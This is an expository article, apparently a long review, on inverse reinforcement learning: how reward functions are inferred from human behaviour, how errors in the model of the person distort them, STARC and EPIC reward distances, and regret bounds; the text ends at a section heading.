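# Learning rewards from human behaviour: when inferred preferences survive errors in the model of the person

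## What is inferred when a reward is learned from behaviour, and where can the model be wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to every step an agent can take, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward, whereas IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026) say in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million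 trips, to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, an approach they call revealed preference. Their method closest to IRL is dynamic discrete choice, which dates from the 1980s and estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data provide little evidence about what a tax cut would do. A team that included Rust estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then simulated how they would behave under other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

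In both fields, preferences do not appear in the data and must be inferred. To get from actions to rewards, a learner needs a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns the way a person with that reward would act. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete behavioural model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Any model simple enough to use will therefore be wrong somewhere. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay that sets out a programme of research on how much such errors affect the inferred reward, says that IRL may be a feasible way to learn human preferences if errors in the reward stay roughly in proportion to errors in the model. If they do not, the essay concludes, researchers should probably give up on IRL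 for this purpose.

### A decision problem in miniature

The usual mathematical description of the person's situation is a Markov decision process. Suppose that Alice has a paper to write and two days left, and that one day's work is enough. (The example simplifies one by Steinhardt and Evans, whose essay on the pitfalls of IRL comes up again below.) The process has these parts:

- A set of states. Here they are "two days left", "one day left", "finished" and "missed".
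- A set of actions, here "work" and "wait".
- A transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. In this case nothing is uncertain: working finishes the paper, and waiting on the last day misses the deadline.
- A starting state, or a probability for each possible one. Alice starts with two days left.
- A reward function R(s, a, s'), which scores the step from state s by action a to state s'. Alice gains 3 from finishing and loses 1 through the tedium of the work, so the step that finishes the paper is worth 2. Every other step is worth 0, including anything she does after the paper is finished or missed.
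- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Let γ be 0.9.

The return of a course of events is its total discounted reward, G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected return. IRL treats a person's observed behaviour as a policy.

Most behavioural models also use the optimal value of an action, Q\*(s, a). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

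Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ' Q\*(s', a') ]

On the last day, working has an optimal value of 2 and waiting has 0. With two days left, working still has a value of 2, while waiting has 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because Alice can still write the paper tomorrow. An optimal policy takes only the actions with the highest Q\* in each state, so if Alice acts optimally, she works at once.

### Three models of choice

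Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2023) call standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the person follows an optimal policy. Ng and Russell started from this assumption, but it does not allow for mistakes, so a single day of waiting would rule out the reward function given above.

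The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σₐ' exp(β Q\*(s, a'))

The papers call β the temperature, although a larger β means less randomness. With β = 1, Alice works with probability 0.88 on the last day, when waiting is worth 2 less to her than working. With two days left, the difference is only 0.2, and she works with probability 0.55.

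In the maximal causal entropy model, the person does not slip. Randomness is part of what they pursue. They choose the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how random they are, and α sets the weight of this bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β, but a "soft" value replaces Q\*:

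Qˢ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σₐ' exp( Qˢ(s', a') / α ) ]

This difference changes the predictions. With α = 1, Alice works on the last day with probability 0.88 under both models. With two days left, she works with probability 0.67 under the soft value and 0.55 under the Boltzmann formula. The Boltzmann probability is lower because the formula values waiting as if Alice were certain to choose well tomorrow, whereas the soft value accounts for the randomness in tomorrow's choice, including the 12% chance that she lets the deadline pass.

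Skalse and Abate defend the bonus for acting at random as a rough picture of limited rationality. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because a mistake on the faster route has worse consequences. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about entropy, and they derive the same formula another way. In dynamic discrete choice, the person chooses perfectly but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those circumstances add a random term with a Gumbel distribution to the reward of each action, the person's choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities of the maximal causal entropy model. Choice data of this kind therefore cannot distinguish a taste for randomness from gaps in the observer's records.

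### What the learner settles on

Skalse and Abate describe the learning problem in a way that applies to any algorithm built on a given behavioural model. Let R\* be the person's true reward function and let g be the process that really turns rewards into behaviour, so that the learner observes the policy g(R\*). The learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data it settles on some reward function R_h that would produce the observed behaviour if f were true:

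f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The model is correctly specified if f and g are the same function, and misspecified otherwise. Both functions cover everything that determines how a reward leads to a policy, so a wrong discount factor or transition function makes f differ from g, just as a wrong decision rule does.

Suppose that Alice follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, but the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The learner sees her work with probability 0.67 on the first day and 0.88 on the second. Under its model, a reward of 2 for finishing on either day predicts 0.55 for the first day, which is too low. A reward function that fits both probabilities gives her 2 for finishing on the last day and about 2.5 for finishing a day early. The learner therefore wrongly infers that Alice prefers to finish early, and watching her work on more papers would only make it more certain.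 Whether an error of this size matters depends on how one measures the distance between two reward functions. Other reward functions also fit her behaviour, as is usually the case even when the model is correct.

The equation describes the limit of infinite data. A real learner has a finite sample and may also search too narrow a family of functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls searching too narrow a family statistical misspecification and distinguishes it from behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not generate the behaviour. More data and larger neural networks help with sampling error and narrow function families, but they don't correct a wrong f.

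How much a wrong f matters depends on the purpose. Some engineers use IRL for imitation. They want a machine that drives or walks as the demonstrator does, so any reward that leads to the right behaviour will do. Rawat and Rust note that if the learner sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the maximal causal entropy model (with α = 1) reproduces the observed policy perfectly, whatever produced that policy, including mistakes. If Alice keeps putting off a paper that she badly wants to finish, this reward function gives putting it off a higher reward than working on it.

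That is harmless if the aim is to copy Alice, but the result is close to useless if the aim is to find out what she wants so that a machine can help her get it. Helping her often means doing something she did not do herself, so the machine needs the true reward, or something near enough to it, to tell her goals from her failures to reach them. Skalse and Abate wrote both of their papers mainly with this second aim in mind.

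### Where the model can go wrong

The most obvious place for the model to be wrong is the decision rule. All three standard models assume that the person plans over the whole future, or at least that the calculation behind the person's choices covers it, whereas people plan only a limited distance ahead, and less under time pressure. The models also assume a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even work that explicitly models human error has tended to keep this assumption, although a person who is still learning a task will act differently next week with the same preferences.

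A learner can also choose the right kind of rule but give it the wrong parameters, such as a β that models the person as too precise, or the wrong discounting of delayed rewards. The standard models discount exponentially, so each further day shrinks a reward by the same factor, and a preference between two dates does not change as the dates approach. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under it, value drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently afterwards. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for today, tomorrow and the day after, putting a chore off until tomorrow halves its weight, and when tomorrow comes, putting it off another day halves its weight again.

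Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a task and does it on the ninth. They fixed the disutility of the work at 1 and ran IRL on her choices day by day to estimate the reward she attaches to finishing. One model assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, meaning that the reward for finishing was smaller than the disutility of the work. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because this model could explain her choices only by treating them all as very noisy. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

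The model can also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk, when they actually wanted coffee (another example from Steinhardt and Evans). Inattention can cause similar errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that IRL typically assumes the person understands the task completely and accurately. It describes a comparison on simulated behaviour in which the fitted reward function could include a bonus for crossing patches of ice, so a failure to notice the ice could be mistaken for a preference for crossing it. The data can also leave out something the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers settings such as medicine,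 where a near-optimal decision can look poor because the clinician was responding to something that was never recorded.

The model can also be wrong about which options the person had. If it includes an action the person could not take, the learner may infer that the person places a high value on avoiding that action.

The remaining part of the model is noise, a term that can mislead because many human lapses follow a pattern. A Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best action as a random slip whose probability depends only on how much worse it is than the best action. But people forget some passwords and not others. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner that watches someone reset the same password every week might infer that the person intends to reset it.

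### How far people depart from the standard models

Skalse and Abate cite *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that human behaviour differs observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. For this study of imitation algorithms, the team trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. In two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered robot hand, human operators provided demonstrations that the team could compare with those of a trained reinforcement learning agent. The operators sometimes sat idle, perhaps to think, so in the same situation they would mostly do nothing and occasionally make the relevant move. Their actions may also have depended on more than the current state, which a policy in the sense used here does not allow. The algorithm settings that worked best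 on the artificial demonstrations were not the best on the human ones.

Two tasks are limited evidence, as Orsini and colleagues say. Part of the gap arose because the operators could stop when they judged the task done, while the agents had to run for exactly 200 steps. The study measured how well algorithms imitate, but did not test whether a Boltzmann or entropy model fits people's behaviour, or whether a reward inferred from that behaviour would be wrong.

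*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Kim and colleagues recorded 52 people guiding a figure across a simulated road, and used existing data on 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They fitted two models to each dataset. One was a standard entropy-based method, which assumes planning over the full future, and the other was a variant that mixes several planning depths and lets the mixture change with the situation. On held-out episodes, the variant's top prediction of the next action was correct 64.7% of the time for road crossing, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% compared with 62.9% for driving. Some of the gain may have little to do with foresight, because a mixture of policies is a more flexible predictor than a single policy. The reward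 function learned with limited foresight was consistent with the one learned by the standard method.

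## When is a learned reward close enough to the true one?

Any claim that a learning method is robust needs a standard for how close a learned reward must be to the true one. We can try possible standards on a small example, the error about Alice, whose reward for finishing her paper a day early was estimated at about 2.5 instead of 2.

### Why numerical distance fails

In a finite environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The obvious way to compare two such lists is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Alice's true reward and the inferred one differ by 0.5 in only one entry, so their L2 distance is 0.5.

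L2 distance can mislead because rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every entry of R by 100 also multiplies the value of every policy by 100, so R and 100R rank all policies the same way. But for Alice's reward, the L2 distance between them is about 280. If Alice's reward is instead divided by 1,000, the result is less than 0.006 from its own negative, even though the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other.

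*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses both cases to argue that L2 distance measures the wrong thing. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) raises the same objection to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's earlier analysis, which used the squared distance between reward parameters.

### Two standards of equivalence

A reward function matters for how it ranks policies. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they agree on which policies are best, and the same policy order if they agree on how every pair of policies compares, including pairs where neither is optimal. Rewards with the same policy order always have the same optimal policies, but rewards with the same optimal policies may rank the other policies differently.

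Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, so that a reward function is three numbers and a policy is three probabilities. The rewards (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1) have the same optimal policy, which is always to take the first action, but they rank the other two actions in opposite orders.

Alice's case is similar. Her best policy is to work at once under both the true reward and the inferred one, but the two rewards rank some worse policies in opposite orders. Waiting today and working tomorrow is worth 1.8 under either reward. Working today with probability 0.8, and otherwise never working, is worth 1.6 under her true reward and 2 under the inferred one.

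If a machine can always find and carry out an optimal policy, its learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. In practice, optimisation often stops short of the optimum, and actions can become unavailable. If the first of the three actions becomes unavailable, a machine using the learned reward (3, 2, 1) will take the second action, which is the worst one for a person whose true reward is (3, 1, 2).

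### The changes that preserve the policy order

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions give the same ordering of policies in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ that gives a number to each state, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

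One can think of Φ(s) as a loan. The person receives it, discounted, on entering a state and repays it on leaving. Over a whole course of events, each loan cancels against its repayment one step later, and only the starting state's term is left:

G₂ = G₁ − Φ(s₀)

Every course of events from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. For Alice, let Φ be 1 for "one day left" and 0 everywhere else. Waiting today now earns 0.9, and anything she does on the last day earns 1 less than before. Waiting and then working is still worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, and missing the deadline is still worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Someone who read this reward function entry by entry might conclude that Alice enjoys putting things off, although it ranks policies the same way as the original.

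Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and showed that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Whether the terms it adds to the reward cancel depends on the discount factor but not on where actions lead.

S'-redistribution, by contrast, depends on where actions lead. It changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping their expected value the same:

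E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S')]

Here S' is the random next state. Suppose a bus arrives on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. A reward of 5 for arriving on time and −5 for arriving late has an expected value of 3. So does a reward of 0 for arriving on time and 15 for arriving late, although it appears to favour lateness. Both rewards rank policies the same way, because the person can choose whether to take the bus but not whether it is late. The definition also allows any change to the reward for a step that has probability zero.

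Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of policies. It does change the predictions of the Boltzmann-rational model, because larger rewards make serious mistakes rarer.

The reason that no other change preserves the policy order is geometric. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards:

J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a, s') R(s, a, s')

The weight η^π(s, a, s') is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s and moves to s'. The weights of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A reward function defines a slope over this space. If two reward functions rank all policies the same way, their slopes have the same direction and can differ only in steepness, which corresponds to positive scaling.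 Any other difference between the rewards is perpendicular to the space and does not affect how policies compare. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution account for exactly these differences.

Far more changes preserve the optimal policies alone. One can pick any new value ψ(s) for each state and then choose any rewards that satisfy

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γ ψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were already optimal. How far the other actions fall below ψ(s) is completely free. In the three-action example, this means that the first action must stay on top and the other two can take any lower values.

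### Building the STARC distance

Each standard only gives a yes or a no. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate call an analysis based on such standards somewhat blunt, because it cannot tell a small error from a large one. For that one needs a distance that ignores the three harmless changes and measures whatever is left. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call their solution STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. It is a family of distances, and the version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

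1. Remove shaping and redistribution. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only in these two ways, take the one with the smallest L2 length. Call it c(R).
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its own length to get s(R), which removes scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure. Take half the L2 distance between the two results: d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

With one state and three actions, potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and redistribution does nothing because there is only one next state. Subtracting the average from a reward therefore gives its shortest version. For (3, 1, 2), this is (1, −1, 0), which has length √2. Dividing by that length gives (0.71, −0.71, 0). The table compares this reward with four others.

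| Reward | Average removed | Normalised | L2 distance from (3, 1, 2) | STARC distance from (3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 5) | (5, −5, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 7.7 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | 2.8 | 1 |

By L2 distance, (10, 0, 5) is by far the furthest from (3, 1, 2), although both rank the policies in the same order. The STARC distance between them is 0. (1, 3, 2) ranks the policies in the opposite order, so its STARC distance from (3, 1, 2) is 1, the maximum.

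After the first two steps, every reward that distinguishes between policies is an arrow of length 1, so the distance between two such rewards is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their arrows. Skalse and Abate write that a distance near 0.5 means that two rewards are approximately orthogonal, but their formula gives about 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees. A distance of 0.5 is a large error either way, since it is also the distance between any reward that distinguishes between policies and one that is indifferent among them.

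Alice's two rewards are about 0.35 apart by this measure (taking the inferred figure as exactly 2.5). A change of 0.5 in a single entry has this much effect because it raises the advantage of finishing today over finishing tomorrow from 0.2 to 0.7.

Finding the shortest version of a reward exactly is practical only in small environments. For larger ones, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues offer another way to carry out the first step. Fix some policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and let V^π(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. Then compute

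c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γ V^π(S')]

This is potential shaping with V^π as the potential, followed by an average over next states. It requires only sampling from the environment and estimating V^π, which are routine in reinforcement learning.

### What a small distance guarantees

A distance between rewards is useful if it indicates how much could go wrong when someone optimises one reward in place of the other. Write J\*(π) for the value of a policy under the true reward R\*, and J_h(π) for its value under the learned reward R_h. Suppose that a machine moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good according to R_h. The true loss from the move is J\*(π₁) − J\*(π₂). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that every move of this kind satisfies

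J\*(π₁) − J\*(π₂) ≤ U · (max J\* − min J\*) · d(R\*, R_h)

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. It gives the loss a scale, since a loss of 5 is large if the gap is 6 but small if it is 6,000. Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some move that R_h endorses loses at least

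L · (max J\* − min J\*) · d(R\*, R_h)

A complete distance is large only when some move does much harm. The full definition adds a condition for rewards that rank all policies equally. Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank policies in the same order.

In the example with three actions, suppose the true reward is (3, 1, 2) and the learned one is (1, 2, 3). A machine that fully optimises the learned reward takes the third action and gets a true reward of 2 instead of 3, a loss of half the possible range. But a machine that starts with the first action and stops at the second, which has a higher learned reward, falls from 3 to 1 and loses the full range. The definitions cover both cases, while ordinary regret covers only the fully optimised one.

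STARC distances are also essentially the only ones that are both sound and complete. For any sound and complete distance, the worst possible loss, as a fraction of the range, lies between L times and U times the distance. Given any two such distances, each must therefore lie between fixed multiples of the other, a relation called bilipschitz equivalence. Skalse (2025), in an essay also called *STARC*, concludes that nobody can improve on these distances without giving up some of their properties.

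That conclusion is right for this definition of loss, but the constants can make a large difference. L and U depend on the environment, and the theorem does not guarantee that they are close to each other or to 1. Two equivalent distances must approach zero together, yet for the same pair of rewards one might be 0.1 and the other 0.4. Knowing that a learned reward is "within 0.1 of the truth" is therefore not enough to tell how much a person could lose unless we also know the distance and the environment.

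Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested how well different distances between reward functions correlate with regret, counting only the regret of optimal policies. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between the two rewards in a pair. A STARC distance that used the sampling-friendly first step had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, which rose to 0.873 when they measured lengths by absolute values instead of squares. EPIC, the best-known earlier distance, had a correlation of 0.778.

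A second experiment used a simulated robot arm, for which the distances could only be estimated from samples. The estimates put four altered rewards in the expected order of distance from the original, but the values were unreliable. One of the four differed from the original only by potential shaping, so its true distance was 0. Its estimated distance was about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2, probably because the method turns all sampling noise into positive distance. Such estimates can help rank learned rewards, but they cannot show that any of them is close to the true one.

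### Why the EPIC distance does not work here

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and it became the most widely used distance of its kind. It too removes harmless differences before comparing rewards. EPIC adjusts the reward for each step by subtracting the average reward available from the state the step leaves and adding the discounted average available from the state it reaches, along with a constant. This cancels any potential-based shaping. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out, this distance does not depend on scale, constant shifts or shaping.

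However, EPIC computes these averages over a fixed distribution of states and actions, which need not match where actions lead. It therefore does not remove S'-redistribution, and it treats the two bus passengers above as different even though no policy can satisfy one of them better than the other.

This makes EPIC unsuitable for studying IRL. Skalse and Abate show that, starting from any reward function, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Each of the three standard behavioural models predicts the same behaviour for both rewards, so a learner with a perfect model of the person could still end up almost as far from the true reward as EPIC can measure. No question about the effect of a wrong model would then have an interesting answer.

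Researchers also disagree about what counts as a large loss. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that EPIC bounds the regret of optimal policies, whereas Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound. Both results are correct because they measure loss against different quantities. The EPIC bound is relative to the overall size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in value. Suppose that shaping has filled a reward function with entries in the thousands, but the best policy is worth only 1 more than the worst. Even the worst policy would then satisfy a guarantee that the loss is small compared with the thousands.

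EPIC does not satisfy completeness either. In an environment where only one action in one state earns any reward, one reward function could give 1 if the action leads to place A and 0.1 if it leads to place B, and a second could swap the two numbers. Under either function, a policy is better the more often it takes that action, however likely the action is to lead to A or B. Yet the EPIC distance between the two functions is greater than zero.

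Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be independent of the environment, which helps anyone who does not know where the reward will be used. The two passengers, for example, would no longer rank policies alike if the buses became less reliable. Gleave and colleagues also found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in unseen environments.

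DARD, a successor to EPIC, takes the environment into account. Wulfe and colleagues proposed it in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), partly because EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. But DARD does not remove redistribution either, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example in which the rewards for impossible steps change the DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for DARD.

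### Is worst-case regret too strict?

The STARC distance counts every difference in how the two rewards rank policies, including differences that may never matter. For Alice, the most harmful change of policy that does not lower her inferred reward is from waiting today and certainly working tomorrow to working today with probability 0.72 and otherwise never working. Both policies are worth 1.8 under the inferred reward, but their true values are 1.8 and 1.44, so the change loses 18% of the range. It is hard to imagine an assistant recommending it. An assistant that simply optimises the inferred reward will tell Alice to work at once, and she will lose nothing.

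Skalse and Abate concede that their definition of regret is quite strong and that weaker guarantees might allow more permissive distances. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers several alternatives, including one that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies, and the error about Alice is zero by that measure.

The case for the stricter standard is that nobody knows in advance which policies an optimiser will have to choose between. It may stop early, start from an odd place or lose access to the best option. A learned reward that puts policies in the right order is safe in all these situations, provided that the environment stays the same, whereas one that only has the right optimal policy is safe only if the optimiser reaches that policy. But the stricter standard makes negative results harder to interpret. If a learner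 fails it, a large loss is possible for some pair of policies, but may not be likely for the policies that anyone would use.

The standard is arguably too lenient in one respect. It measures losses against the gap between the best and worst policies, and in many real tasks the worst policy is a catastrophe. If a crash reduces a driver's reward by 10,000 and a slow route reduces it by 10, a guarantee of losing at most 1% of the range still permits a loss of 100, ten times the loss from the slow route.

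### Low error on the training data

All of these distances require the true reward, so a researcher can compute them in a simulation or reason about them in a proof, but cannot measure them for a real person. Developers of reward-learning systems usually check instead whether the learned reward makes accurate predictions, on average, for examples like those in the training data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues examined this standard in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. They also proved that, for any fixed level of error, a learned reward can reach that level on some realistic data distributions and still lead to a policy with large regret. Both results hold because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution.

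A simplified version of the argument shows how. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and action, that true rewards range from 0 to 1, and that the examples follow a distribution D over state-action pairs. The average error is

ε = E_D |R_h(s, a) − R\*(s, a)|

If every pair has a probability of at least d under D, the error for any single pair is at most ε/d, since a larger error would push the average above ε. Summed over time with discounting, the errors can change the value of a policy by at most ε / (d(1 − γ)). The learned reward may undervalue the truly best policy by this amount and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount, which gives

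regret ≤ 2ε / (d(1 − γ))

So if the data cover every state and action, the regret goes to zero as the error does. But the error may have to be very small for the bound to be useful. With 1,000 equally common state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 20,000ε. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, when the highest possible return is 10, the average error must be at most 0.00005. If the data leave out any pair, d is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

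The negative result can be shown with any bad policy whose visited state-action pairs make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Suppose the learned reward gives those pairs the maximum reward of 1 and is exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it because the policy appears to earn the highest possible reward at every step.

Better data cannot always prevent a learned reward with a low average error from overrating a bad option. Suppose a machine must choose among many options, 5,000 of which are bad. However the designers spread their examples, at least one bad option will account for no more than 1/5,000 of the data. A learned reward could rate that option as highly as the best one and still have an average error of at most 0.0002. A fixed threshold for acceptable average error will therefore fail if there are enough bad options.

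These are worst cases, and a learner's actual errors need not be as harmful. But optimisation makes harmful errors more likely to matter, because a search for the highest learned reward tends to find options that the learned reward overrates. It also shifts behaviour away from the distribution on which anyone checked the error.

A common precaution is to penalise the machine for moving too far from a reference policy that resembles the training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues found that similar problems persist under such penalties. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which also studies a penalised objective, bounds regret using the learned reward's error on the examples for which the learner requested labels and a coverage factor, which is larger when those examples cover less of the behaviour that optimisation might produce. If the rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage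 factor can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore concentrates on choosing examples that keep the coverage factor small.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that a cleverer learner cannot avoid the problem in general. Let ε now stand for the error that remains even for the best reward function the learner is able to represent, and let C measure how poorly the data cover the relevant choices. For every learner, there is some true reward for which, with a probability that does not vanish, the regret is at least of the order of

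√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N)

Here R_max is the bound on rewards, |F| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and N is the amount of data. More data shrinks the second term but does not change the first, and poor coverage magnifies both.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models, which are learned reward functions, and the performance of policies trained on them. Models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The method of measuring accuracy also significantly affected how well it predicted performance.

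In IRL, low prediction error is even weaker evidence that the learned reward is close to the true one, because the data contain no rewards to predict. A learner can only check its predictions of the person's behaviour, and these can be perfect even when its model of the person is wrong, as they were for the learner that misjudged Alice.

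## What can behaviour reveal if the model of the person is right?

If the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of the person, it learns some reward function R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = f(R\*). R\* is usually not the only reward function that does. Two people can want different things and still behave identically, and no amount of observation will then reveal the difference. Skalse and Abate call this the ambiguity of f, which groups R₁ and R₂ together exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Economists and statisticians would call the reward only partially identifiable.

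Ambiguity also limits what a learner can achieve with a wrong model. Suppose f predicts the same policy for two rewards, R₁ and R₂, that are a distance D apart, and a person follows that policy. A learner that assumes f could infer either reward. The person's true reward must be at least D/2 from one of them, so the learner's error may be at least D/2. This limit holds unless the person's actual decision process, g, never produces the ambiguous policy. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness rules out that exception, because it requires that a model also lead to an acceptable reward when it is correct.

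### What optimal behaviour leaves open

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from optimal control decisions. The paper also gives the simplest reason to doubt that behaviour can identify a reward function, which is that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. To deal with this problem, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that depend only on the state and make a given policy optimal. They then picked the one that best separated the observed policy from its alternatives, which gives the learner a single answer but no evidence that it is the right one.

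We can rule out the constant reward by assuming that the person takes every optimal action with positive probability. Someone with a constant reward would then sometimes take each available action, so a person who always takes the same one must have some other reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under this assumption, optimal behaviour determines only the set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that without the assumption, optimal behaviour does not determine even the set of optimal policies.

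In the earlier environment with one state and three actions, a person with rewards (3, 1, 2) who acts optimally takes the first action every time. The learner can infer that the first action is best, but the rewards (3, 2.99, 0) and (3, 0, 2.99) would lead to the same behaviour. The STARC distance between those two rewards is 0.86, close to the limit of 0.87 for two rewards that share a single best action in this environment. So even a learner with a perfect model of the person may get the ranking of policies badly wrong. Skalse and Abate expect the worst case to be large in most environments, although they did not calculate it.

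In an environment with one state and two actions, a policy is just the probability of taking the first action, so knowing which action is better is enough to rank all policies. In every larger environment, some reward functions share their optimal policies but rank the others differently. Particular observations can still settle the ranking. For example, if a person choosing among three actions switches between the first and the second, those two must be equally good and the third worse, so policies that take the third less often are better.

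In practice a learner sees only what a person does in the states they visit, and an optimal person may never visit many of the states. If Alice acts optimally, she works at once and is never in the state "one day left". Given the rest of her reward function, the learner can infer only that finishing on the last day is worth less than about 2.2 to her, because otherwise she would have waited. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, people take every action sometimes, so the learner eventually sees what they do in every state they can reach.

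### Why noise carries information

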